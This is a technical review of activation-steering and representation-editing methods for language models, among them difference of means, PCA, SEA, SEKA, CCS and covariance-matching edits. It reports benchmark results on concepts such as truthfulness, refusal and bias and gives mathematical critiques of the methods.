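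Other sources confirm the two facts that cause the fault. The developer describes repeng as applying PCA to the differences, and scikit-learn's PCA routine centres its input before the SVD, according to documentation reproduced on a University of Bremen course page. An engineer can avoid the fault by using the difference of means, alternating the signs or running an SVD without centring.

The bug report does not cover repeng's normal use, where both prompts vary. Centring removes $m$ there too, but what remains can still point along the concept. The library's example dataset cuts each statement off at many different points, and the gap between the "honest" and "untruthful" activations may well be larger at some points than at others. PCA can detect that variation, which would explain why the developer's honesty vector visibly worked.

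*Two bugs in repeng* also reports that, for vectors with more than 500 coordinates, the library used a randomised SVD without fixing the random seed, so identical inputs gave different vectors on each run. The difference was too small to notice with strong concepts, but with weak ones the cosine similarity between runs dropped to between 0.52 and 0.90. A likely reason is that the leading singular values were close together, which makes the top direction hard to determine.

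### How well do the vectors steer?

Im and Li compared four ways of computing the vector on a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. All four methods steered at layer 13, with a strength chosen on separate questions. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the model chose the answer showing the behaviour this often:

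| Method | Promoting the behaviour | Suppressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 75% | 18% |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 57% | 28% |
| PCA on differences | 53% | 41% |
| PCA on activations | 53% | 45% |

For refusal, PCA on differences gave 64 per cent in both directions, so changing the sign of the vector made no difference.

The format of the questions may explain much of PCA's failure. The two prompts in a pair contain the same question but end in different answer letters. If the desired answer is A in some pairs and B in others, each difference includes plus or minus the vector between the two letters. Averaging the differences cancels this vector, but PCA can return it instead of the concept's direction, with or without centring. That would also explain why the two kinds of PCA scored so similarly. The PCA vectors may also have been too weak, since they had length one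 and were multiplied by at most 3, while the difference of means kept its natural length.

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from lists of features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that split activations into many rarely active features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that expressed it. The negative examples were ordinary responses to other instructions, written by the model to be steered. Each method had 144 training examples per concept. The tests covered two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

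The benchmark tests detection and steering. Detection measures how well a method separates new texts with the concept from texts without it, including texts that use a related word in a different sense. Steering applies the vector while the model responds to everyday instructions. A language model then gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on any one makes it zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

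| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes edits to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes small additions to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
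| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, and steered about twice as well as LAT or PCA. But asking for the concept in the prompt scored nearly four times as high on steering as the difference of means. Prompting also improved with the larger model, from about 0.7 to 1.07, while the difference of means barely changed.

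These results are weaker evidence against PCA on contrasting prompts than they seem. The benchmark's PCA used only texts that expressed the concept and subtracted their mean, so it found how those texts differed from one another. Its version of LAT paired activations at random, and neither method had matched pairs because the positive and negative responses answered different instructions. The detection scores also need some caution, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

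### Why can a direction detect a concept without controlling it?

The problem is clearest in the last row of the table, where the linear classifier was almost perfect at detection but steered worse than PCA. *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 experiment on Llama 2, found something similar with pairs of more and less pleasant scenarios. Logistic regression was best at telling which scenario was more pleasant, with about 83 per cent accuracy, but steered significantly worse than other methods in later layers. PCA on the pair differences did better in another test, which deleted each method's direction from the representations. PCA and the difference of means were among the few methods for which this removed most of the linearly readable information.

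A direction $v$ that detects a concept may not be useful for steering. It detects the concept if $v^\top h$ is reliably higher when the concept is present, but its effect on behaviour depends on the later layers. If $g$ is the gradient of some measure of the behaviour with respect to the activation $h$, adding $\alpha v$ to $h$ for small $\alpha$ changes that measure by about $\alpha\, g^\top v$. The value of $g^\top v$ can be zero or negative even when $v$ is a good detector.

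In the running example, the best linear classifier uses the direction $(9,-2)$. Suppose the later layers respond to $h_1 + 5h_2$. Adding $(1,0)$, the direction between the class means, raises the response by 1, but adding $(9,-2)$ lowers it by 1 because of the negative weight on the second coordinate, which helps detection.

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* that the difference of means can have the same problem. They studied the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module, in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. For each head, they computed the difference of means for corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They kept the heads that detected the concept well, with a minimum AUROC of 0.8 to 0.9 depending on the model and concept.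 They then steered each of these heads separately at more than 40 strengths and discarded any strength that broke the model's answers.

For some heads, adding the vector consistently suppressed the concept and subtracting it promoted the concept, even though the vector pointed towards the positive examples. One such vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength rose.

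Torop and colleagues selected three inverted and three regular vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, so their main sample of 45 of each kind says nothing about how common inversion is. A fuller count for Gemma does:

| Where the vector was added | Candidates | Strongly inverted | Strongly regular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 529 | 42 | 52 |
| Whole layers | 91 | 0 | 9 |

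"Strongly" here means that steering changes the concept score by at least 0.3 and that the score rises or falls nearly steadily as steering strength increases. Among single heads, inversion was almost as common as the expected effect, but no whole-layer vector showed it this strongly. The whole-layer result matters for the earlier comparisons because AxBench and Im and Li both steered whole layers.

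A linear approximation suggests why heads and layers differ. If the positive prompts produce more of the behaviour, $g^\top m$ should be positive for the whole layer. That total sums contributions from many components, and some can be negative if others outweigh them. A head that counteracts the rest could therefore detect the behaviour well, even though steering along its direction would reduce the behaviour. Torop and colleagues do not test this explanation.

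They do offer a way to find inverted heads without generating text. They steer one head and measure whether the activations of later heads move towards or away from their own concept directions. The score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. They then used it to correct inference-time intervention, which steers the heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors with negative scores improved the results by between 0.9 and 138 per cent in 27 of 30 experiments, and the three failures were all in Qwen.

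Step 4 of LAT has the same weakness, because labels show only which end of a component the positive examples lie on. Finding which sign promotes the behaviour requires steering the model in both directions or measuring the effect on later layers.

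## How does spectral editing of activations steer a language model?

Spectral editing of activations (SEA) multiplies each activation by a matrix, so the change depends on the activation, whereas steering with a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount. *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same decomposition as SAL, but with activations from good and bad answers in place of labels.

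### SEA step by step

SEA needs a set of prompts, each with a desirable answer and an undesirable one, such as a true answer and a false one.

1. Run the model on each prompt three times. The prompt alone gives the neutral activation $h$, the prompt with the desirable answer gives the positive activation $h^+$, and the prompt with the undesirable answer gives the negative activation $h^-$. Each is the output of an MLP module at the last token.

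2. Estimate two cross-covariance matrices from the $n$ prompts:

$$\Omega^+ = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,(h_i^+)^\top, \qquad \Omega^- = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i\,(h_i^-)^\top.$$

3. Compute the SVD of each. The left singular vectors of $\Omega^+$ rank directions in the neutral activations by how strongly they covary with the positive ones, and those of $\Omega^-$ do the same for the negative ones.

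4. Choose a threshold $K$, such as 99.8 per cent. For each matrix, find the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ squared singular values make up at least that share of the total. Keep the top directions of $\Omega^+$, and delete the top directions of $\Omega^-$ and keep the rest. This gives two orthogonal projections, $P_+$ and $P_-$.

5. While the model runs, apply both projections to the MLP output $z_t$ at every token $t$ in the last $L$ layers, and add the results: $\tilde z_t = (P_+ + P_-)\,z_t$.

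6. Rescale each coordinate $i$ so that its overall size across the tokens is the same as before:

$$z'_{t,i} = \tilde z_{t,i}\,\sqrt{\frac{\sum_s z_{s,i}^2}{\sum_s \tilde z_{s,i}^2}}.$$

The nonlinear version applies a function $\phi$ to every coordinate, makes the same edit to the transformed activations and then applies the inverse of $\phi$. Qiu and colleagues introduced it because truthful and false answers formed partly separate clusters in the activations of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, but biased and unbiased answers did not. For $\phi$, they tried the hyperbolic tangent, the exponential linear unit (ELU) and the squared exponential $\exp(-z^2/2\alpha^2)$.

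### Truthfulness and bias

To test truthfulness, Qiu and colleagues fitted SEA to 2,000 questions from HaluEval, a dataset of factual and hallucinated answers, and evaluated it on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Their main measure, MC1, is the percentage of questions for which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any other option. Linear SEA raised MC1 from 36.96 to 39.41 on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, a gain of about 20 questions. Inference-time intervention scored 37.01, and fine-tuning with LoRA on the same number of examples scored 35.01. A second measure, MC2, compares the total probability of the correct answers with that of the incorrect ones. SEA raised this score from 54.68 to 57.15, but DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of different layers, reached 60.84.

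The setting that scores 39.41 edits 21 of the model's 32 layers and raises the time per question by 21 per cent, from 4.90 to 5.93 seconds. The 3.67 per cent increase given in the paper's introduction is for a version that edits four layers and scores 38.31. Computing the projections took about two and a half minutes, compared with 20 minutes for LoRA.

The gain was much smaller when the model wrote its own answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 33.29 to 33.66 per cent, while LoRA reached 42.35 per cent.

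The bias test used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Each question came with enough context to determine the answer, so "unknown" was always wrong. The table gives MC1 for TruthfulQA and accuracy for BBQ, both as percentages.

| Model | TruthfulQA, unedited | TruthfulQA, linear SEA | BBQ, unedited | BBQ, linear SEA | BBQ, nonlinear SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | 37.0 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
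| LLaMA 2 Chat 13B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 70B | 37.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 34.3 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Linear SEA made little difference outside the model Qiu and colleagues used for most of their experiments. The nonlinear version did much better, raising BBQ accuracy on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B from 43.02 to 56.17 per cent with the squared exponential. "Unknown" answers fell from 19.6 to 8.1 per cent, which may account for much of the gain. The model also gave fewer stereotyped answers when the correct answer went against the stereotype (42.6 per cent, down from 52.0).

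The nonlinear edit lowered accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 22.83 to 14.90 per cent, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.78 to 51.93 per cent. Qiu and colleagues attribute these drops to the inverse functions, which are only approximate.

The inverse used for the squared exponential is a very rough approximation. The function gives $z$ and $-z$ the same value, so no inverse can recover the sign. The inverse printed in the paper, $-2\alpha^2\log y$, also returns $z^2$ rather than $z$, so a coordinate of $-0.5$ would come back as $0.25$ without any projection. The functions that have inverses gained much less, reaching 48.06 per cent with the hyperbolic tangent and 46.57 with ELU. Some of the 13-point gain might therefore come from distorting the activations in the last two layers, the only ones this version edits. Running the model with the function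 and its inverse but no projection would show how much. Accuracy generally improved with more demonstrations, which suggests that the projections contribute something.

### Why does neither projection work alone?

Using only the positive projection lowered MC1 on LLaMA-2-Chat-7B from the unedited model's 36.96 to 26.56, and using only the negative one lowered it to 34.88. Qiu and colleagues suggest that each projection makes up for information that the other loses.

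The formulas support this, but they also suggest that most of the lost information has nothing to do with truthfulness. This is an inference from the algebra, not a finding of the paper. The two texts in a pair share the same instructions, worked examples and question, and differ only in the final answer. Let $s$ be the average of $h^+$ and $h^-$, and let $\delta$ be half their difference. Then

$$\Omega^+ = \mathbb{E}[hs^\top] + \mathbb{E}[h\delta^\top], \qquad \Omega^- = \mathbb{E}[hs^\top] - \mathbb{E}[h\delta^\top].$$

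The first term comes from what the two texts have in common, and it is identical in both matrices. If it is much larger than the second, the top directions of both matrices mostly reflect shared content, such as the topic of the question. Only subtracting one matrix from the other isolates the contrast:

$$\Omega^+ - \Omega^- = \mathbb{E}\big[h\,(h^+-h^-)^\top\big].$$

SEA never computes this difference, but adding the projections does something similar. Let $Q_-$ be the projection onto the directions that $P_-$ deletes, so that $P_- = I - Q_-$. The sum is then

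$$P_+ + P_- = I + (P_+ - Q_-).$$

Before rescaling, a direction keeps a weight of one if it is among the top directions of both matrices or of neither. It gets a weight of two if it is a top direction only for the positive answers, and zero if it is a top direction only for the negative answers. Shared content cancels out of the edit, but only when SEA uses both projections.

The positive projection alone does so much damage because $P_+$ deletes more than half of all dimensions in each of 21 layers. With 2,000 prompts, $\Omega^+$ has at most 2,000 non-zero singular values, while the activations have 4,096 coordinates. The negative projection deletes the strongest shared directions, which the model also needs.

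This account also fits another of the paper's experiments, in which Qiu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of taking the last one. MC1 was 36.96, the same as the unedited model's score. The prompt's tokens come before the answer, so their activations are the same in both texts. Including them in the average makes $\Omega^+$ and $\Omega^-$ nearly equal, so the edit has almost no effect.

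The algebra also casts doubt on the evidence for rescaling. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the two projected activations instead of adding and rescaling them, MC1 fell to 35.86, and they concluded that rescaling helps. But if the projections almost add up to the identity, their average is about half the original activation, so the drop may just come from halving the MLP's output.

The best evidence that SEA uses the contrast between positive and negative examples comes from swapping them. With equal numbers of top directions, the swap changes the sum to $I - (P_+ - Q_-)$, which is the opposite edit. MC1 fell to 35.13, below the unedited model's score, as expected if the original edit makes the model more truthful.

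### A contrast that SEA can miss

A small example shows how much the edit depends on the threshold. Suppose that the first coordinate reflects the topic of the question, the second covaries more with true answers, and the third covaries more with false ones:

$$\Omega^+ = \begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Omega^- = \begin{pmatrix}10&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The topic alone accounts for 95.2 per cent of the squared singular values in each matrix, and the top two directions account for 99.05 per cent. The result depends on $K$ as follows:

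| Threshold $K$ | Weight on topic | Weight on second coordinate | Weight on third coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a threshold of 95 per cent, both matrices have only the topic above the cut-off, and at 99.8 per cent, both have everything above it. In either case the projections add up to the identity, so SEA changes nothing. Subtracting the matrices would have revealed the contrast without a threshold. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, MC1 peaked at a threshold of around 99.5 per cent and declined at higher thresholds.

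The example leaves out the rescaling, which would undo the doubling of the second coordinate and divide zero by zero for the third. In a real network each singular direction is spread over many coordinates, so rescaling reverses only part of the edit. How much it reverses depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinate axes.

SEA can also miss a contrast that is the same for every prompt. Suppose that true answers always add a vector $v$ to the shared activation and false answers subtract it, so $h^\pm = s \pm v$. A difference of means would find $v$. But centring the activations, as SEA's derivation assumes, removes $v$ and makes the two matrices identical. Without centring, their difference is $2\,\mathbb{E}[h]\,v^\top$. Its left singular vector is the direction of the average neutral activation, and its right singular vector is the direction of $v$. SEA uses only left singular vectors, so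 it mainly responds to how the contrast varies from prompt to prompt.

### SEA as a baseline in 2026

SEA did poorly when Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues compared it with their own method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026). In one test, a model wrote about everyday activities such as grocery shopping while each method steered it towards one of seven emotions. In another, the target was a personality trait. A language model scored how strongly each text expressed the target, from 0 to 100, and the comparison included only steering strengths that kept the text fluent and on topic.

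| Model | Emotion, unsteered | Emotion, SEA | Personality, unsteered | Personality, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 17.7 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.7 | 20.9 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.2 | 24.8 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

Steering with a plain difference of means scored 58.6 on emotions with Llama. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, at most 2 per cent of the replies under SEA expressed the target concept, about the same as without steering. Some of the sample SEA replies that Xenos and colleagues print are identical to the unsteered ones.

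SEA's competitors ran this test, and their set-up probably put SEA at a disadvantage. Xenos and colleagues edited a single layer in each model, whereas SEA's best TruthfulQA result came from editing 21 layers. Their general procedure also averages activations over all the tokens of a prompt, and SEA's gain in MC1 disappeared when Qiu and colleagues did the same. The scores are therefore weak evidence about SEA as its developers used it, though they are consistent with the small gains that linear SEA made on most models in 2024.

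### SEKA: highlighting part of a prompt

*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies SEA's decomposition to attention, to make a model focus on a passage the user has marked. Its method is called Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA). In an attention head, each token $i$ has a query vector $q_i$ and each token $j$ has a key vector $k_j$. Token $i$ attends to token $j$ according to the score $q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the vectors. PASTA, an earlier highlighting method, changes the attention weights after the model has computed them. This requires storing the full table of weights, which FlashAttention and similar fast implementations don't do. SEKA avoids this by editing the keys instead.

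The training examples are sentences such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds." The positive version puts a relevant question before the sentence, the negative version puts an unrelated question there, and the neutral version has no question. Li and colleagues record the keys of the answer tokens, here "capital", and compute $\Omega^+$, $\Omega^-$, $P_+$ and $P_-$ for each set of keys in each layer, much as in SEA. When the model runs, SEKA changes only the keys of highlighted tokens:

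$$k_j' = k_j + \tfrac12\big(g_+P_+k_j + g_-P_-k_j\big).$$

The gains $g_+$ and $g_-$ set the strength of the edit. A single SEA projection deletes the directions outside the chosen subspace, but SEKA keeps them because it adds to the original key. SEKA edits only heads whose keys differ enough, on average, between the relevant and the irrelevant question. These heads are mostly in the middle and later layers.

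One test, CounterFact, gives the model an old fact and then a new one that contradicts it, for example that a basketball player now plays baseball. The new fact is highlighted. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one. "Random" means SEKA with random projections instead of learned ones, applied to the same selected heads.

| Model | No highlighting | Asterisks around the text | PASTA | SEKA | Random |
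|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 45.0 | 57.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 86.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 63.1 |

SEKA scored almost perfectly on all five models. But random projections achieved over 90 per cent of its improvement on three of them, so most of the benefit there came from amplifying the highlighted keys rather than from the learned directions. The learned directions mattered far more on Gemma 3 12B, where random ones achieved only a third of the improvement.

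The tuned settings also suggest that the contrast between relevant and irrelevant questions has a limited role in the projections. Li and colleagues tuned SEKA separately for five models and three tasks, and the best $g_-$ was zero in 12 of the 15 cases. With $g_-$ at zero, SEKA uses only $P_+$, which does not depend on the negative examples, so the shared content no longer cancels. The negative examples still help to choose the heads, which can matter a great deal. In a task that asks Qwen3 4B to replace gendered pronouns with "they", using random projections on every head reduced the stricter score from 88.66 to 36.95, compared with 90.52 for the unsteered model.

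Amplifying a key does not always increase attention to it. With $g_-=0$, the edit adds a multiple of $q_i^\top P_+k_j$ to the attention score, which can be negative. On Gemma 3 12B, the best setting for the pronoun task was $g_+=-0.5$, which shrinks the highlighted keys along the learned directions, so the user has to try both signs, as with LAT.

SEKA helped less on the other tasks when the model already did well. Highlighting the sentence that states a person's occupation raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy at naming it from 79.8 to 91.0 per cent. On the pronoun task, plain asterisks did slightly better than SEKA on both Qwen3 4B and 14B. Li and colleagues also tested questions about 30 passages, where models tend to overlook answers in the middle. Highlighting the middle passages improved accuracy there, but highlighting all the passages sometimes made the problem slightly worse.

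SEKA's clearest advantage over PASTA is its efficiency. With prompts of about 4,400 tokens on Qwen3 8B, SEKA raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 0.58 seconds, while PASTA raised it to 1.58 seconds and nearly doubled memory use.

### Choosing directions for each prompt

Adaptive SEKA (AdaSEKA) avoids some of this tuning by combining projections from four datasets. For each dataset $m$, it takes the top five left singular vectors $u_{m,r}$ of $\Omega^+$ and their singular values $\sigma_{m,r}$. It then compares them with the query $q$ of the prompt's last token:

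$$a_m = \sum_{r=1}^{5}\sigma_{m,r}\,q^\top u_{m,r}.$$

AdaSEKA divides these numbers by the largest absolute value among them and uses the results to weight the four projections. It scored about the same as SEKA on most CounterFact tests, but lower on Gemma 3 12B, at 92.5 per cent. On the pronoun task, it raised Gemma 3 4B's score from 41.3 to 93.8, while SEKA reached 81.5. Two of the four datasets come from the benchmarks' training sets, so these results don't show how well AdaSEKA would handle an unfamiliar task. In the speed test, AdaSEKA took 0.82 seconds per prompt.

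The formula for $a_m$ is flawed because it depends on the sign of $u_{m,r}$, which the SVD, like PCA, does not determine. Reversing the sign leaves the projection the same but flips the sign of that vector's contribution to $a_m$, so the weights can depend on which sign the numerical routine happens to return. This might be why the best gain for Gemma 3 12B on CounterFact was $-5$, while it was $+3$ for every Qwen3 model. Squaring $q^\top u_{m,r}$ would remove the dependence, but it would also rule out negative weights.

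## What do covariances add to a difference of means?

A difference of means depends only on two averages, not on how activations vary around them. According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the averages are enough if both groups of activations are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. Adding the difference of means then turns one distribution into the other, and no other map does so with less movement. If the covariances differ, the shifted activations have the target group's mean but not its covariance.

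The method also assumes that the two sets of examples differ only in the concept. If most of the joyful texts in the training data are about weddings, the vector will point partly towards weddings, and adding it will bring weddings into unrelated answers. Covariances can help with both problems.

### Filtering the vector

Xenos and colleagues propose Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which is meant to remove accidental features such as the weddings. It requires examples of several classes, for instance seven emotions, and computes a vector for a target class $t$ as follows.

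1. Average the means of all $n$ classes to get the grand mean $\mu_G$, and subtract it from the target's mean: $\delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_G$.
2. Compute each class's scatter around the grand mean, $S_c = C_c + \delta_c\delta_c^\top$, where $C_c$ is the covariance within class $c$.
3. Subtract the other classes' average scatter from the target's, with a weight $r$:

$$D_t = S_t - \frac{r}{n-1}\sum_{c\neq t} S_c.$$

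4. Take the top $k$ eigenvectors of $D_t$ as the columns of a matrix $U$, and project the mean difference onto them: $v = UU^\top\delta_t$.

These eigenvectors maximise $\mathrm{tr}(U^\top D_t U)$ over all sets of $k$ orthonormal directions. The target's activations are large along these directions, and those of the other classes are small. CCS shares this idea with contrastive PCA and Fisher's discriminant.

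Suppose that the first coordinate measures the concept and the second the topic. The target's examples are lopsided, so $\delta_t = (1,2)$, which is mostly topic. The other classes cover many topics and vary a lot along the second coordinate. With $r=1$,

$$D_t = \begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&7\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top eigenvector is proportional to $(2,1)$, so with $k=1$ the steering vector's concept component is twice its topic component. In the plain mean difference, the concept component was half the topic component.

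Xenos and colleagues tested this on ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the examples into five topics and compared a balanced set with one of the same size in which about 90 per cent came from one topic. Steering with the unfiltered $\delta_t$ scored 0.565 with the balanced set and 0.306 with the skewed one, a loss of 46 per cent. CCS, which uses no topic labels, lost only 12 per cent and scored 0.543 with the skewed set. Deleting the true topic direction, which requires the labels, gave 0.583. The cosine similarity between the steering vector and the topic direction was 0.849 without the filter and 0.071 with it.

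The filter can fail when there are only two classes. Their displacements from the grand mean are equal and opposite, so at $r=1$ the means cancel and $D_t$ is the difference between the two covariance matrices. In the running example the classes have the same covariance, so $D_t$ is zero. With $k=1$ and $r$ slightly below 1, CCS would project the mean difference onto $(0.26, 0.97)$, which is nearly all irrelevant variation. With $r$ slightly above 1, it would project onto $(0.97, -0.26)$, which is close to the right direction.

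### How well CCS steers

The main comparison covers three models and four benchmarks. AxBench scores run from 0 to 2, and the other scores in the table run from 0 to 100. "Prompting" means giving the model a short instruction to express the concept.

| Benchmark | Model | No steering | Difference of means | CCS | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
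| | Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 60.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 58.6 | about 78 | 74.3 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 19.7 | 61.9 | 80.1 | 66.3 |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 23.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 76.7 |

The fourth benchmark is TruthfulQA, which scores truthfulness and informativeness together. CCS raised the score from 51.8 to 80.3 on Llama and from 79.5 to 92.2 on Gemma. Prompting reached 58.7 and 71.9, though it clearly beat CCS on AxBench. CCS beat all six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but its margin on the personality benchmark with Llama was only 83.1 to 82.9.

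A language model did most of the scoring. In a blind study, 23 people rated responses from five of the conditions, and their ratings put the conditions in the same order as the model's scores. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 93 to 80 per cent with CCS, from 91 to 71 per cent with prompting, and from 36 to 10 per cent with the difference of means.

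CCS's lead depends partly on how much loss of quality one accepts. For personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues counted only steering strengths that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. With a threshold of 90, CCS improved personality scores by 17 per cent over no steering, while Linear-AcT, a rival method described below, improved them by 25 per cent. That comparison slightly favours Linear-AcT, because its average leaves out a trait for which none of its steering strengths met the threshold on Gemma.

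### Is the gain due to covariances?

Part of CCS's advantage comes from the grand mean, which involves no covariances. On AxBench, CCS beat the difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points. Adding the filter to a vector that already used the grand mean gained only 0.17 to 0.19 points, so the grand mean accounts for about half of the improvement or more. When Xenos and colleagues applied the filter to the ordinary difference of means, it gained 0.28 to 0.36 points, so the filter and the grand mean seem to remove some of the same unwanted content.

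Writing style is one likely source of that content, because different models wrote AxBench's positive and negative examples. A difference of means therefore includes the difference between the two models' styles. One model wrote the texts for all the concepts, so subtracting their average removes most of this difference.

Xenos and colleagues tuned $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept. On AxBench, this raised scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points over fixed values of $k=32$ and $r=1$, nearly as much as the filter added after centring. The filter therefore contributes little on this benchmark when the values are fixed. The comparison somewhat favours CCS, because the tuning used the test prompts and the difference of means had no comparable settings to tune. However, CCS with fixed values still beat every rival in 10 of the 12 combinations.

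In 5 of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, tuning selected $r=0$. In those cases, the filter does not depend on the other classes' scatter and amounts to PCA on the target class's activations after subtracting the grand mean.

TruthfulQA provides better evidence that covariances help. It has two classes, truthful and untruthful, so $\delta_t$ points in the same direction as the difference of means and is half as long. Any improvement must therefore come from the filter. On Gemma, the score rose from 84.8 with the difference of means to 89.3 with fixed $k$ and $r$, and to 92.2 when they were tuned.

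### Matching the spread

CCS uses covariances to choose a better vector, but it still moves every activation in the same direction, and only the length of the move can vary. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) let the edit change the spread of the activations as well. They look for the smallest affine edit that gives the source class of activations the statistics of the target class, while leaving target activations unchanged.

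If only the means have to match, the answer is the difference of means. Let $s(x)$ be the edited version of a source activation $x$, and let $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$ be the source and target means. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|s(x)-x\|^2 \;\ge\; \|\mathbb{E}[s(x)]-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2 = \|\mu_+-\mu_-\|^2,$$

and a shift by $\mu_+-\mu_-$ reaches this minimum. If the covariances $C_-$ and $C_+$ have to match too, the smallest edit is

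$$x \mapsto \mu_+ + F(x-\mu_-), \qquad F = C_-^{-1/2}\big(C_-^{1/2}C_+C_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_-^{-1/2}.$$

In one dimension, $F$ is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. If the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the edit is $x \mapsto 3+2x$. When the covariances are equal, $F$ is the identity and the edit is only a shift.

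This formula also comes up in optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. If both classes are Gaussian and the cost is the squared distance, no other way of moving the source onto the target is cheaper. The total cost is

$$\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(C_-) + \mathrm{tr}(C_+) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big(\big(C_-^{1/2}C_+C_-^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term comes from moving the mean, and the rest comes from changing the spread. In the one-dimensional example, they are 9 and 1. If the classes are not Gaussian, the edit still matches their means and covariances, but the distributions can differ in other ways.

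Singh and colleagues tried both edits on the biographies from the attribute-removal experiments. They used a small neural network to guess which biographies were about men, steered those towards women's biographies, and then trained a new classifier to predict professions.

| Encoder | TPR gap, unedited | TPR gap, LEACE | TPR gap, means | TPR gap, means and covariances | Accuracy, means | Accuracy, means and covariances |
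|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 | 79.7% | 78.3% |

Matching the means did about as well as LEACE, which also only equalises the means. Matching the covariances as well reduced the remaining gap by 26 to 39 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Neither edit has a strength to tune and both use the same means, so this improvement comes from the covariances. Matching them also broke up gender clusters, leaving about 52 per cent of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours with the same gender label, as expected by chance in this dataset.

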